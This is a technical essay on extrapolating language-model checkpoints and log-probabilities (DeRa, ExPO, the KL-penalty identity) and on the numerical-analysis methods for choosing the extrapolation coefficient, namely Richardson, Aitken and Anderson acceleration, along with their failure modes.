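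Mirror ascent is an easier case for extrapolation than real training, because it adjusts the probabilities directly. Ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts a model's parameters, and this can move an answer's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose answer A has reward 1 and probability 10 per cent, B has reward 0.9 and probability 70 per cent, and C has reward 0 and probability 20 per cent. One gradient step on the three logits, with a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty, raises the average reward from 0.73 to 0.76. But it lowers the probability of A, the best answer, to 9.7 per cent, because B's higher probability gives its logit a larger increase. A mirror-ascent step with η = 1 would raise A to 12.4 per cent. Extrapolating the gradient step would lower A further.

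Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can be severe. They construct a problem where the base model finds the best answer at least once in six tries on average. Policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty toward the base model. The average reward rises throughout, so the reward curve would not show the drop.

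### Decoding-time realignment

Liu and colleagues turned the identity into a practical method called decoding-time realignment (DeRa). Normalising over all possible answers is infeasible, so DeRa normalises over possible next tokens instead, sampling each token from the softmax of the two models' extrapolated logits. Changing α takes no training, so a developer can try many penalties with one pair of models. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a promising β and then retraining at that value, so that only one model has to run afterwards.

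Normalising one token at a time changes the result. Suppose the reference model chooses A or B as the first token with equal probability. A leads to a reward of 1 or 0, equally often, while B always leads to 0.6. Let β = 1 and α = 1.

The exact optimum at the weaker penalty weights each token by the average of e^(2r) over what can follow it. This average is (e² + 1)/2 = 4.19 for A and e^1.2 = 3.32 for B, so A should have a probability of 0.558. DeRa works from the model trained with β = 1, where the averages of e^r are (e + 1)/2 = 1.859 and e^0.6 = 1.822, so A is only 1.020 times as likely as B. DeRa squares that ratio, which gives A a probability of 0.510.

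With a weaker penalty, a model that starts with A can reach the good ending 88 per cent of the time instead of 73, which makes A a better start. DeRa gives the correct probabilities after A, but its probabilities for A and B don't reflect this improvement. Its average reward is 0.743, compared with 0.757 for the exact optimum.

For any positive α, DeRa consistently gives too little weight to tokens that leave the reward uncertain. This is because raising e^(r/β) to the power 1 + α and then averaging gives a result at least as large as averaging first and then raising to that power, and the gap grows as the possible rewards become more spread out. The approximation is exact if the answer is one token long, or if the first token always determines the reward.

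### Does it match retraining?

The direct test is to train a second model with the weaker penalty and compare it with the extrapolated one. Liu and colleagues first tried this with a small summarisation model and an artificial reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. Summaries from DeRa and from the retrained models had similar rewards and length distributions.

In their larger test, they trained a T5-Large model to summarize Reddit posts with β = 0.1, then applied DeRa with α from −0.5 to 9, which corresponds to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also retrained models at different penalties, and had PaLM 2, a Google model, judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of DeRa and the retrained models generally agreed, including in the extrapolated range. With both methods, a penalty below 0.1 gave better summaries.

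Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. On this measure, DeRa and the retrained models were close at small α, but the gap widened as α grew. The extrapolated models therefore kept the *same score* as the retrained ones up to larger α than they kept the *same behaviour*. At the largest coefficients, DeRa's text also began to lose coherence.

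*Flexible Realignment*, by Zhu and colleagues, allows a stricter check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at β = 0.01 and again at β = 0.005, with the same learning rate. They also ran DeRa with α = 1 on the β = 0.01 model, which should approximate the β = 0.005 model.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 25.2% | 45.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 26.9% | 46.7% |
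| DeRa from β = 0.01, α = 1 | 36.5% | 58.0% |

Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, has a language model compare answers to a set of prompts. Halving the penalty in training barely changed either win rate, while the extrapolation that should have had the same effect raised them by 11 to 13 points. This is most likely because the DPO runs stopped well short of their optimum. Early in mirror ascent, the log-ratio is about ηtr, which doesn't depend on β, so two short runs with different penalties produce nearly the same model. Extrapolation doubles the log-ratio even when training stops early. The extrapolated model scored better here, but it wasn't the model that the identity predicts.

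The same DeRa setting also raised both scores for Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.2 to 28.6 per cent on AlpacaEval and from 26.2 to 36.3 per cent on Arena-Hard. Smaller models did not benefit reliably. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 15.6 to 9.9 per cent on Arena-Hard, while Llama 3.2 3B rose from 11.6 to 19.8. (The AlpacaEval figures printed for these two small models are identical, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.)

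*Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) applies the identity to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. The paper provides further evidence from a toy model with a known optimum, whose samples closely matched the predicted distributions at several coefficients.

In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) made a more realistic comparison. They trained the image model SDXL at six penalties and used each version to imitate the others. In the 15 cases that needed only interpolation, the average error in PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. With extrapolation, moderate coefficients still worked, but larger ones degraded the images. Manujith and colleagues warn that extrapolating can make the noise variance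 negative, which is invalid. But their two models use the same variance at each step, so it cancels out of the formula, and the damage must have another cause.

### Building the coefficient into a model

DeRa doubles the computation needed to generate text, which later methods try to avoid. Zhu and colleagues train a single model to match the extrapolated token probabilities. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and DeepScaleR, a version of that model given 3,800 GPU-hours of further reinforcement learning. Their own training lasted 200 steps.

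| Model | α | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1 | 30.0% | 80.2% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 0 | 37.5% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Trained on the mixed target | −0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Trained on the mixed target | 0.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Trained on the mixed target | 1 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42% |
| Trained on the mixed target | 9 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 51% |

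A modest α kept DeepScaleR's accuracy and shortened the answers a little more. At α = 9, the answers were shorter still, but the model lost nearly all of the accuracy gain over the starting model. The table doesn't include a model trained toward DeepScaleR itself (α = 0), so we can't separate the effect of extrapolation from that of the extra training. The model trained toward the interpolated target also beat DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, which suggests either that the extra training mattered or that differences of a few points on 30 problems are mostly noise.

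Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include that missing control in *Learning beyond Teacher*. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The teacher averaged 46.0 per cent on four competition tests. A student trained to match it reached 46.5, and one trained toward the extrapolated log-probabilities, with α = 0.25, reached 48.0 after 50 steps, so extrapolation added about 1.5 points beyond copying the teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the teacher to only 46.9. Training could become unstable at α = 0.5, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the student was exploiting tokens with unusually large log-ratios.

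Another approach leaves α adjustable after training. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) copy the model's first layer and set the copy's output projections to zero, so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. They insert the copy at the bottom of the model and train only that layer with DPO. During generation, they run the model both with and without the new layer and mix the two sets of logits. A single model then contains both endpoints, but it still has to process the text along both paths.

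On Qwen2.5-7B, raising α from 0 to 1 improved the Arena-Hard win rate from 45.1 to 50.3 per cent. But it lowered the MT-Bench score for second turns from 6.70 to 5.58, and accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic from 72.7 to 65.5 per cent. The preference data contained only single-turn conversations, which may explain the drop on MT-Bench. The KL penalty normally helps preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, so a method that imitates a weaker penalty should lose some of them.

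### Why weights and logits give different models

The β/(1 + α) identity concerns probabilities, so it covers ExPO only if extrapolating a model's weights also extrapolates its logits. That would be true if the logits were a linear function of the weights. Li and colleagues describe logit extrapolation as a first-order approximation to weight extrapolation. Writing f for the function from weights to logits, and expanding it to second order, puts the difference between the two at about

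½ α(1 + α) · (the second derivative of f along Δθ)

where the derivative measures how much the logits curve over one displacement. For a one-weight model with f(w) = w², take checkpoints at w = 1.0 and w = 1.1. With α = 1, extrapolating the weight gives a logit of 1.44, while extrapolating the logit gives 1.42. With α = 5, the results are 2.56 and 2.26. Multiplying α by 5 has made the gap 15 times as large.

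The experiments don't show that extrapolating either weights or log-probabilities is consistently better. When Liu and colleagues mixed the weights of the Zephyr chat models instead of their logits, MT-Bench scores were lower. Extrapolating the weights of Yang and colleagues' maths teacher gave an average of 45.8 per cent, slightly below the teacher's 46.0. Their extrapolated student did better, but it had additional training, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

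Li and colleagues tested both kinds of extrapolation as a target that a model trains toward between rounds of reinforcement learning. Extrapolating logits gave a higher maths average on OLMo 3 7B (56.4 per cent against 53.7). Extrapolating weights did slightly better on Qwen3-8B (62.7 against 62.5), and better by a wider margin on a benchmark of simulated household tasks (84.4 against 78.1). Their α started at 0.2 and fell toward zero. At 0.2, the factor ½ α(1 + α) is only 0.12, so these tests are weak evidence of how the two methods compare at the larger coefficients that Zheng and colleagues used on shortened DPO runs.

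## What error expansions say about how far to extrapolate

Zheng and colleagues found α by trying several values and keeping the one that scored best. If numerical analysts know how the error of a sequence shrinks, they can calculate how far the limit lies beyond the sequence's latest member without scoring any candidates. They do this with an error expansion, which expresses the remaining error as a sum of terms of known form, ordered by size. When the first term is much larger than the rest, two or three members of the sequence are enough to cancel that term.

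### A limit and a later point

Most of this mathematics concerns the limit that a process would approach if it ran forever. A developer who wants to replace another 200 training steps instead needs the point that training would reach after those steps, which requires a different α.

Suppose one weight's distance from its limit of 1 is 50/k after k steps, so the weight is 0.5 at step 100 and 0.75 at step 200. The displacement between those steps is 0.25, so the limit is at α = 1. At step 400 the weight will be 0.875, which is at α = 0.5. A constant-velocity forecast for step 400 uses α = 2 and gives 1.25, which the weight will never reach.

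The best-scoring model, which is what ExPO searches for, may be at neither point.

### Richardson extrapolation

Lewis Fry Richardson published his method in 1911, for calculations whose accuracy depends on a step size. Suppose that after k steps a process is at

x(k) = x* + Δ/k^p + smaller terms

where x* is the limit, p is a known exponent and Δ is an unknown but fixed vector. After half as many steps, the main error is 2^p times as large. The difference x(k) − x(k/2) is therefore −(2^p − 1) · Δ/k^p, apart from the smaller terms, and adding the right fraction of it to x(k) cancels the main error:

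x* ≈ x(k) + α[x(k) − x(k/2)], with α = 1/(2^p − 1)

This is the extrapolation formula with x(k/2) as the earlier checkpoint and x(k) as the later one. The exponent determines α, so α doesn't need to be tuned. An exponent of 1 gives α = 1, and an exponent of 2 gives α = 1/3.

For example, the perimeter of a regular polygon inscribed in a circle of diameter 1 approaches π as the number of sides n grows, with an error that shrinks as 1/n². A hexagon has a perimeter of 3, and a 12-sided polygon has a perimeter of 3.1058. Extrapolating from these two values with α = 1/3 gives 3.1411, while π is 3.1416. A single polygon would need about 100 sides to come that close. Using α = 1, which would be right if the error shrank as 1/n, gives 3.2117, about twice as far from π as the 12-sided polygon's perimeter.

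The exponent p is therefore important, but it isn't always known in advance. Kjelgaard Mikkelsen and López-Villellas (2024), in *The need for accuracy and smoothness in numerical simulations*, show how to estimate it from the sequence of results. Each time the number of steps doubles, the change in the result should shrink by a factor of 2^p. Going from a triangle to a hexagon changes the result by 0.4019, and going from a hexagon to a 12-sided polygon changes it by 0.1058, a ratio of 3.80. Going on to 24 sides gives a ratio of 3.95. The ratios are approaching 4, or 2², so p is 2. The range where they behave this way is called the asymptotic regime, in which the first term of the error expansion dominates the rest.

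In one test, Kjelgaard Mikkelsen and López-Villellas approximated the area under a curve with thin vertical strips. The exponent was 2 for the smooth curve e^x but 3/2 for √x, which is infinitely steep at zero, so the right α rises from 0.33 to 0.55. In another test, they simulated a howitzer with a known maximum range of about 17.3 km to find which of six standard shell types matched it. One type reached 17,461 metres and the others stayed below 16,900 metres, with estimated errors below half a metre. They trusted those estimates only after checking that the ratios were close to 2, as expected for the simple integration method they used.

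Methods of this kind also work with random data. *A Multi-Step Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation Method for Stochastic Approximation* (Frikha and Huang, 2018) combines two estimates from simulations of different fineness, with weights of −1/(2^p − 1) and 2^p/(2^p − 1). These are −α and 1 + α in our notation.

The expansion describes the late part of a process, and its term Δ/k^p is infinite at k = 0, where fine-tuning starts. Richardson's formula therefore can't use the starting model as the earlier checkpoint, although ExPO does.

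### Why a rate of convergence is not enough

In *On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning*, Bach (2020) asked which training algorithms have an error expansion that Richardson's method can use. Many algorithms have a proof that the error after k iterations shrinks at least as fast as 1/k or 1/k². Such a proof bounds the error's size but not its direction, and Richardson's method can cancel the error only if its direction stays the same from one checkpoint to the next.

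The sequences 1/k and (−1)^k/k both converge to zero. The first is at 0.2 after 5 steps and 0.1 after 10, so extrapolating from those two points with α = 1 gives exactly zero. The second is at −0.2 after 5 steps and 0.1 after 10, so the same α gives 0.4, four times the error at step 10. If the training loss is the square of the error, both sequences have the same loss curve, so you can't tell from the loss curve which case applies.

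An error of 0.4 is also the worst possible here. As Bach points out, with α = 1 the new error is at most the earlier point's error plus twice the later point's error. If both points are already close to the limit, the new error must therefore be small. But a fine-tuning displacement often starts from a model with no preference training, and then the bound allows a large error.

Bach's best case is averaged gradient descent. Gradient descent moves the weights slightly down the slope of the loss at each step, and the averaged version returns the mean of all the weights so far. Averaging reduces the effect of random noise, but the poor early weights still affect the result. Near a well-behaved minimum x*, the error at each step shrinks exponentially, so the sum of the errors converges to a fixed vector Δ. After k steps, the mean is therefore x* + Δ/k plus an exponentially small remainder.

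Richardson's formula with α = 1 removes the Δ/k term and leaves only that remainder. For example, if each step of gradient descent removes a tenth of the error, starting from an error of 1, the average after 100 steps is still 0.1 from the limit. Extrapolating from the averages at steps 50 and 100 cuts that to about 0.001. The gain is so large because the extrapolation discards the early steps: twice the average of all the steps, minus the average of the first half, is the average of the second half. With noisy gradients, the exponential improvement continues only down to the level of the noise.

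Accelerated gradient descent gains nothing from extrapolation. Its momentum makes it converge faster, but it also repeatedly overshoots the minimum and comes back, so the direction of the error keeps changing, as in the alternating sequence. In Bach's test on a quadratic problem with 1,000 weights, extrapolation didn't help, though it did little harm.

Whether extrapolation helps the Frank–Wolfe algorithm depends on the step size. Frank–Wolfe minimises a function within a region that has flat sides and corners. At each step it uses the current slope to pick the corner that looks best, then moves part of the way there. If it moves 1/k of the way at step k, its position is the plain average of all the corners it has picked. The effect of bad early choices then fades only as 1/k and leaves an error in a fixed direction. Extrapolation removes this error, which improves the convergence of the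 function value from 1/k to 1/k². If the algorithm instead moves 2/(k + 1) of the way, later corners count for more, and the effect of early ones already fades as 1/k². The remaining error, also of order 1/k², includes zigzagging between corners, which extrapolation can't cancel. In Bach's experiments on two regression problems, extrapolation helped clearly with the first step size and not at all with the second.

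In both successful cases, the algorithm's output was an average over its history. Developers usually save a model's current weights instead, so there is no average to correct. Near a well-behaved minimum, these weights are more likely to approach their limit geometrically, which calls for a different formula.

### Extrapolating in a penalty

A quantity other than the number of steps can also control the error. Bach, for example, extrapolates in the strength λ of a penalty that makes a problem easier to solve but shifts the answer. If the shifted answer is x* + λΔ plus terms of order λ², one can solve the problem at 2λ and at λ, then extrapolate with α = 1 to estimate the answer at λ = 0.

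For a single weight w with loss ½(w − 1)² and penalty ½λw², the best w is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.833 at λ = 0.2 and 0.909 at λ = 0.1. Extrapolating linearly from these two values to λ = 0 gives 0.985, while the exact answer without a penalty is 1. This is the one-weight case of ridge regression, the standard method of fitting a line while keeping its coefficients small. On a ridge problem with 200 data points, Bach found that extrapolation lowered the best achievable error and worked with larger penalties.

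Using more penalty values cancels more terms in the error expansion. *Extrapolating from Regularised Solutions for Solving Ill-Conditioned Linear Systems in Machine Learning* (Hegde, Cockayne and Oates, 2026) applies this to linear systems that a computer can't solve reliably without a penalty. With n penalties, all proportional to h, the paper's bound on the extrapolation error shrinks as h^n in exact arithmetic.

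Extrapolation in ridge regression looks much like extrapolating log-probabilities, which in the exact case lowers the KL penalty β. One difference is that no finite α brings the KL penalty to zero. Suppose a developer trains one model to its optimum at 2β and another at β, then extrapolates their log-probabilities with α = 1. Apart from a constant, the difference from the reference model's log-probabilities grows from r/β to 1.5r/β, so the effective penalty is two thirds of β. In ridge regression, the same α would remove nearly all of the penalty's effect.

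Extrapolating the probabilities doesn't solve this. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and the reference model gives them equal probability, the better one gets 88.1 per cent at β = 0.5 and 98.2 per cent at β = 0.25. Richardson's formula with α = 1 then gives 108 per cent, because it cancels an error proportional to β, while the actual error shrinks exponentially in 1/β. Bach reports the same obstacle for the Sinkhorn algorithm, which uses an entropy penalty, a close relative of the KL penalty, to find the optimal way of moving one distribution onto another.

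The second difference is whether the penalty's effect is wanted. Bach treats the shift caused by the ridge regression penalty as an error to reduce, whereas preference training uses the KL penalty deliberately to limit how far the model moves from its reference. An α that removed the KL penalty's effect would put all the probability on whichever answer the reward model scores highest.

### Bias from the learning rate

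A run with a fixed learning rate usually never settles. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of data at each step, so the weights end up moving around at random near a minimum. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, worked out where the centre of that movement lies. With a learning rate γ, the long-run average of the weights is

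θ* + γΔ + terms of order γ²

where θ* is the true minimum. The average is off-centre because a minimum is rarely symmetrical. If the loss rises steeply on one side and gently on the other, the steep side pushes the weights back harder, so they spend more time on the gentle side. For a quadratic loss, which is symmetrical, the bias vanishes.

Richardson extrapolation cancels the error terms proportional to the step size γ, but slightly increases random variation. To use it, we average the weights within a run at 2γ and within another at γ, then extrapolate from the first average through the second with α = 1.

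Sheshukova and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, sharpened this result for runs of finite length. The typical error after n steps has a main part that shrinks as n^(−1/2), with the best possible constant, and a smaller part that shrinks as n^(−3/4). This requires a learning rate of order 1/√n, so one must know the run length in advance. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) extends the cancellation to data in which each item depends on the one before, for problems where the updates are linear in the weights.

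Two snapshots from the same run can't be used this way. Once the run has settled, both have the same bias because they share a learning rate. Subtracting one from the other cancels that bias and leaves only noise, so the difference doesn't show which direction would correct it.

### Geometric convergence and Aitken's method

Many processes approach their limit by covering a fixed share of the remaining distance at each step. Alexander Aitken published a method for this case in 1926. It needs three points at equal intervals, x0, x1 and x2. As Saad (2025), in *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations*, derives it, one assumes that the error shrinks by the same unknown factor ρ over each interval:

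x1 − x* = ρ(x0 − x*) and x2 − x* = ρ(x1 − x*)

These are two equations with two unknowns. Subtracting the first from the second gives x2 − x1 = ρ(x1 − x0), so ρ is the ratio of the two displacements. The next displacement will be ρ times the latest one, the one after that ρ² times, and so on. Adding them all up gives ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, so the limit is at

α = ρ/(1 − ρ)

in units of the latest displacement, x2 − x1.

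The mirror-ascent example from the previous section, in which each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, satisfies this assumption exactly. After 0, 5 and 10 steps, the log-ratio has reached 0, 0.4095 and 0.6513 of its final value. The displacements are 0.4095 and 0.2418, so ρ is 0.590 and α is 1.44. Aitken's method gives 0.6513 + 1.44 × 0.2418 = 1.00, which is the correct limit.

To predict the point m intervals ahead, one stops the sum after m terms, which gives α = ρ(1 − ρ^m)/(1 − ρ). Step 20 is two intervals ahead, so α is 0.94 and the prediction is 0.88, which is again correct. Assuming constant velocity would give α = 2 and a prediction of 1.13, which is past the limit.

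The value of α depends on which checkpoints define the displacement. When the displacement ran from step 0 to step 10, the same limit was at α = 0.54. Finding ρ requires more than two checkpoints, and ExPO has only two, so it could not have calculated an α this way.

Aitken's and Richardson's formulas agree if the error shrinks as 1/k^p and the checkpoints are at steps that double, such as 100, 200 and 400. The displacement then shrinks by a factor of 2^p each time, so ρ is 1/2^p and Aitken's multiplier, ρ/(1 − ρ), equals Richardson's, 1/(2^p − 1). With evenly spaced checkpoints, they differ. If the error is exactly 1/k, applying Aitken's method at steps 5, 10 and 15 only reduces it from 0.067 to 0.05. Jbilou (2026), in *A survey of scalar and vector extrapolation*, notes that Aitken's method fails for such slowly converging sequences, in which each displacement is eventually almost as long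 as the last.

Jbilou also warns that the method becomes unstable when the two displacements are nearly equal. Increasing ρ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises α from 9 to 19. At ρ = 1, the weights move at a constant velocity and have no limit.

The α values that Zheng and colleagues found by search do not correspond to a common limit toward which all their shortened DPO runs were slowing down. If they did, doubling the length of a run would less than double its displacement, so 1 + α, the total distance to the limit measured in displacements, would fall by less than half. For runs of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the full length, the chosen values of 1 + α were 26, 9, 3.5 and 1.5, each less than half of the one before.

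### Many directions at once

A language model's weights can move in billions of directions, and the movement need not slow down at the same rate in all of them. If one direction has ρ = 0.5 and another has ρ = 0.9, their limits are at α = 1 and α = 9. Using α = 1 for both would remove only 11 per cent of the remaining error in the slow direction, while using α = 9 would overshoot the limit in the fast direction by eight times the remaining error.

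Anderson acceleration, which Donald Anderson published in 1965, handles several directions at once. Let g be the rule that turns the current weights into the next ones, such as one step of gradient descent. At the limit, g(x) = x, so g(x) − x measures how far x is from settling. The method takes the last few points x_i and chooses coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined g(x_i) − x_i as small as possible. It then combines the g(x_i) with the same coefficients to get the next point. In a linear problem where the error has two parts that shrink at different rates, three points are enough to cancel both parts.

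Saad separates methods like Anderson acceleration from extrapolation proper, which uses only the points themselves. Anderson acceleration also needs g, so a developer must be able to run the training step and can't use the method with only two downloaded checkpoints. *Shanks and Anderson-type acceleration techniques for systems of nonlinear equations* (2020) places it closer to quasi-Newton methods, which estimate curvature from recent steps. Bach suggests Anderson acceleration for the oscillating sequences that Richardson's method can't improve, because it can adapt to curvature in several directions.

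Saad gives three reasons why such methods are hard to use in deep learning. Each random batch changes the function that training is minimising, the loss has many minima of different quality, and a method that uses the last m steps must store about 2m extra vectors, each as large as the model. He tried several of these methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They reduced the training loss much faster than plain SGD, although SGD hadn't converged when the test ended. One of them, reduced rank extrapolation, generalises Aitken's method to vectors and uses only the points, but it worked poorly unless he trained on each batch for five steps in a row. Fine-tuning normally changes the batch at every step, so this is some evidence against applying Aitken-style formulas directly to neighbouring checkpoints.

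Another option is to extrapolate during training, as *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) does between rounds of preference training. It treats each round as a step of the proximal-point method, a standard algorithm that improves an objective while penalizing distance from the current point. After each round, it extends that round's change by a fixed fraction, as in Nesterov's momentum method. The paper contrasts this with ExPO's interpolation assumption, which it calls strong. Later training can also correct an overshoot between rounds, whereas ExPO's extrapolated model is the final product.

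### What the theorems assume

Richardson's and Aitken's formulas are algebraic and work for any sequence that has the right expansion. Proving that a training algorithm produces such a sequence is hard, and the proofs mostly rely on convexity. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads toward the lowest point.

Bach's theorems for averaged gradient descent and Frank–Wolfe require a convex loss with a single minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Dieuleveut and colleagues and Sheshukova and colleagues assume strong convexity, which means the curvature is at least some fixed positive value everywhere. Sheshukova and colleagues cite some work on the learning-rate bias for non-convex losses, but it requires a condition that ties the steepness of the loss to its height above the minimum. Bach leaves the extension to non-convex losses open.

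A language model's loss isn't convex. It may have many minima and many directions in which it hardly changes, so Δ need not exist and the weights need not have a single limit. A smooth loss is convex near a minimum where it curves upward in every direction, so the theorems are a reasonable guide to the last part of the approach to such a minimum. For the rest of a fine-tuning run, they only suggest patterns to look for.

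If a schedule lowers the learning rate to zero, the weights stop moving whether or not they have reached a minimum. A formula fitted to the slowing movement may then estimate where the schedule would stop the run rather than the location of a minimum, which could be much further on.

### The α for each regime

A straight path through weight space doesn't determine α. Li and colleagues justify their extrapolation with evidence that fine-tuning paths are nearly straight and that interpolating between checkpoints on a path doesn't raise the loss. This evidence supports trusting the direction of the displacement. But mirror ascent also follows a straight path, and a constant-velocity forecast overshoots on it.

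If the weights drift linearly, at a nearly constant velocity, α depends only on the horizon and there is no limit to estimate. But the drift has to end eventually. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated an RLVR run from its checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose as they moved the target out to about step 900 (α = 2), then fell.

If the weights are only moving at random around a fixed point, the best guess for any later position is that point. With two checkpoints far enough apart to be independent, the best estimate of that point is their average, which means an α of −0.5.

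In the table, t0 and t1 are the steps of the two checkpoints and t' is the target step. For geometric approach, ρ is the ratio of the latest displacement to the previous one, measured over equal intervals, and m is the number of further intervals. The last column uses checkpoints at steps 100 and 200 to predict step 400, with p = 1 for the power law and ρ = 0.5 for geometric approach.

| Regime | α for a later point | α for the limit | Example: α for step 400 |
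|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drift | (t' − t1)/(t1 − t0) | No limit | 2 |
| Power-law approach, error ∝ 1/t^p | [1 − (t1/t')^p] / [(t1/t0)^p − 1] | 1/[(t1/t0)^p − 1] | 0.5 |
| Geometric approach | ρ(1 − ρ^m)/(1 − ρ) | ρ/(1 − ρ) | 0.75 |
| Noise around a fixed point | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

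## How extrapolation breaks down numerically

Two checkpoints determine a line, but they don't show whether the weights are changing more slowly, which parts of training have already finished, or how much of the displacement is due to chance. Any of these can make an extrapolated model worse, and the resulting errors grow with α at different rates.

### Curvature of the path

Suppose θ(t) is the value of one weight at step t, and a line passes through its values at t0 and t1. At a later step t', the weight differs from the line by

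½ θ''(ξ) · (t' − t0)(t' − t1)

where θ'' is the rate at which the weight's velocity changes, taken at some step ξ between t0 and t'. The product of the two distances equals α(1 + α)(t1 − t0)², so doubling α more than doubles the error.

For example, suppose a weight starts out moving at 0.00002 per step and loses a thousandth of that initial speed at every step. By step 300 it has moved 0.0051. Extrapolating to step 600 (α = 1) predicts a total movement of 0.0102, but the true figure is 0.0084. Extrapolating to step 900 (α = 2) predicts 0.0153 instead of 0.0099. The error has tripled, from 0.0018 to 0.0054, and is now more than half the true movement.

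The quality of a straight-line fit would not have revealed this problem. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of a quantity's variation that the fitted line accounts for. In this example, R² is 0.998 over the first 300 steps and still 0.96 over all 900, even though the weight has slowed to a tenth of its original speed by the end.

Predicting checkpoints that were not used to fit the line is a harder test. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) fitted lines to the main component of the weight changes in the first ten checkpoints of RLVR runs, then predicted the next five. R² was below zero for more than half of the parameter updates, meaning the forecast was worse than always guessing the average of the later values. The test is severe, because five neighbouring checkpoints may differ so little that their average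 is a very good guess. Still, the result shows that a line that fits earlier checkpoints well can predict later ones poorly.

### Noise in the checkpoints

Training on random batches pushes a checkpoint slightly off the smooth path. The extrapolated weights are (1 + α)θ1 − αθ0, so if θ0 is the exact starting model, extrapolation multiplies the noise in θ1 by 1 + α. At α = 9 that is a tenfold increase. If both checkpoints have independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the result is

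σ²[(1 + α)² + α²]

At α = 9 the variance is 181σ², so a typical error is 13.5σ. In the worst case, the two errors point in opposite directions, and the combined error can be up to 1 + 2α, or 19, times the larger one. Hegde and colleagues prove the general version of this bound, in which the multiplier is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

Fitting a line to many checkpoints reduces the noise. With n checkpoints at steps t_i, whose average is t̄, the variance of a least-squares forecast is

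σ²[1/n + (t' − t̄)² / Σ(t_i − t̄)²]

At α = 9, using 11 evenly spaced checkpoints reduces the typical error from 13.5σ to 9.1σ, and using 101 reduces it to 3.2σ. When RELEX, the many-checkpoint method of Wei and colleagues, predicts step 500 from steps 1 to 75, it multiplies independent noise by about 2.5. A line from the exact starting model through step 75 multiplies that noise by 6.7. Keeping only one direction for each block of weights also raised accuracy on MATH by 0.3 to 1.5 points compared with fitting the raw weights.

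But training noise isn't independent across checkpoints. Each random push stays in the weights, as in a random walk. If all the noise is of this kind, the checkpoints in the middle add no information about the average velocity, which depends only on where the weights started and finished. Fitting a line to all the checkpoints then gives a slope estimate with 20 per cent more variance than using only the first and last.

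A random walk can also look orderly. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies walks with no preferred direction using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In a long walk through a high-dimensional space, a single direction accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance, and the position along it traces half a cosine wave. A straight line fitted to that curve has an R² of 0.986.

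This matters for judging RELEX, which relies on a leading component that a straight line fits with an R² above 0.98 for most blocks of weights. Wei and colleagues measure displacements from the starting model, not from the average position. For a random walk, this turns the half cosine into a quarter of a sine wave and lowers R² to 0.96. In their example block, the leading component has 81 per cent of the variance of the top five, compared with about 84 per cent in a pure random walk. Neither the R² nor the share of variance is therefore good evidence of steady drift. The accuracy of the extrapolated models is much better evidence, since the best forecast for a random walk is its latest position (α = 0), and there is no reason for a model to get better at mathematics as it moves further in a random direction. Real training probably combines drift with random movement, as the variances in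 Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's tests on image classifiers resembled those of a random walk with drift.

### Overshoot in finished directions

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss removes a fixed share of the remaining error at each step, and a larger share in directions where the loss curves more steeply. Call the starting error 1 and the error at the later checkpoint e. Extrapolating from the starting model gives an error of

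(1 + α)e − α

If training has finished in that direction, e is close to 0 and the result is close to −α, so the weight overshoots its target by about α times the distance it travelled during training.

The table compares a slow direction, which loses 0.1 per cent of its error at each step, with a fast one, which loses 4.9 per cent. The checkpoints are at steps 0 and 100, and extrapolating with α = 1 is meant to approximate step 200.

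| Direction | Error at step 100 | Extrapolated error | True error at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.905 | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| Finished | 0.007 | −0.987 | 0.00004 |

The forecast is very accurate in the slow direction but very inaccurate in the one that has already finished learning. The finished direction is also steeper, which is why it finished early, so errors there affect the loss more. With a learning rate of 1, training cuts the total loss from 0.025 to 0.0004 by step 100, and extrapolation then raises it back to 0.024. Using one α for all the weights helps with what the model is still learning but damages what it has already learned.

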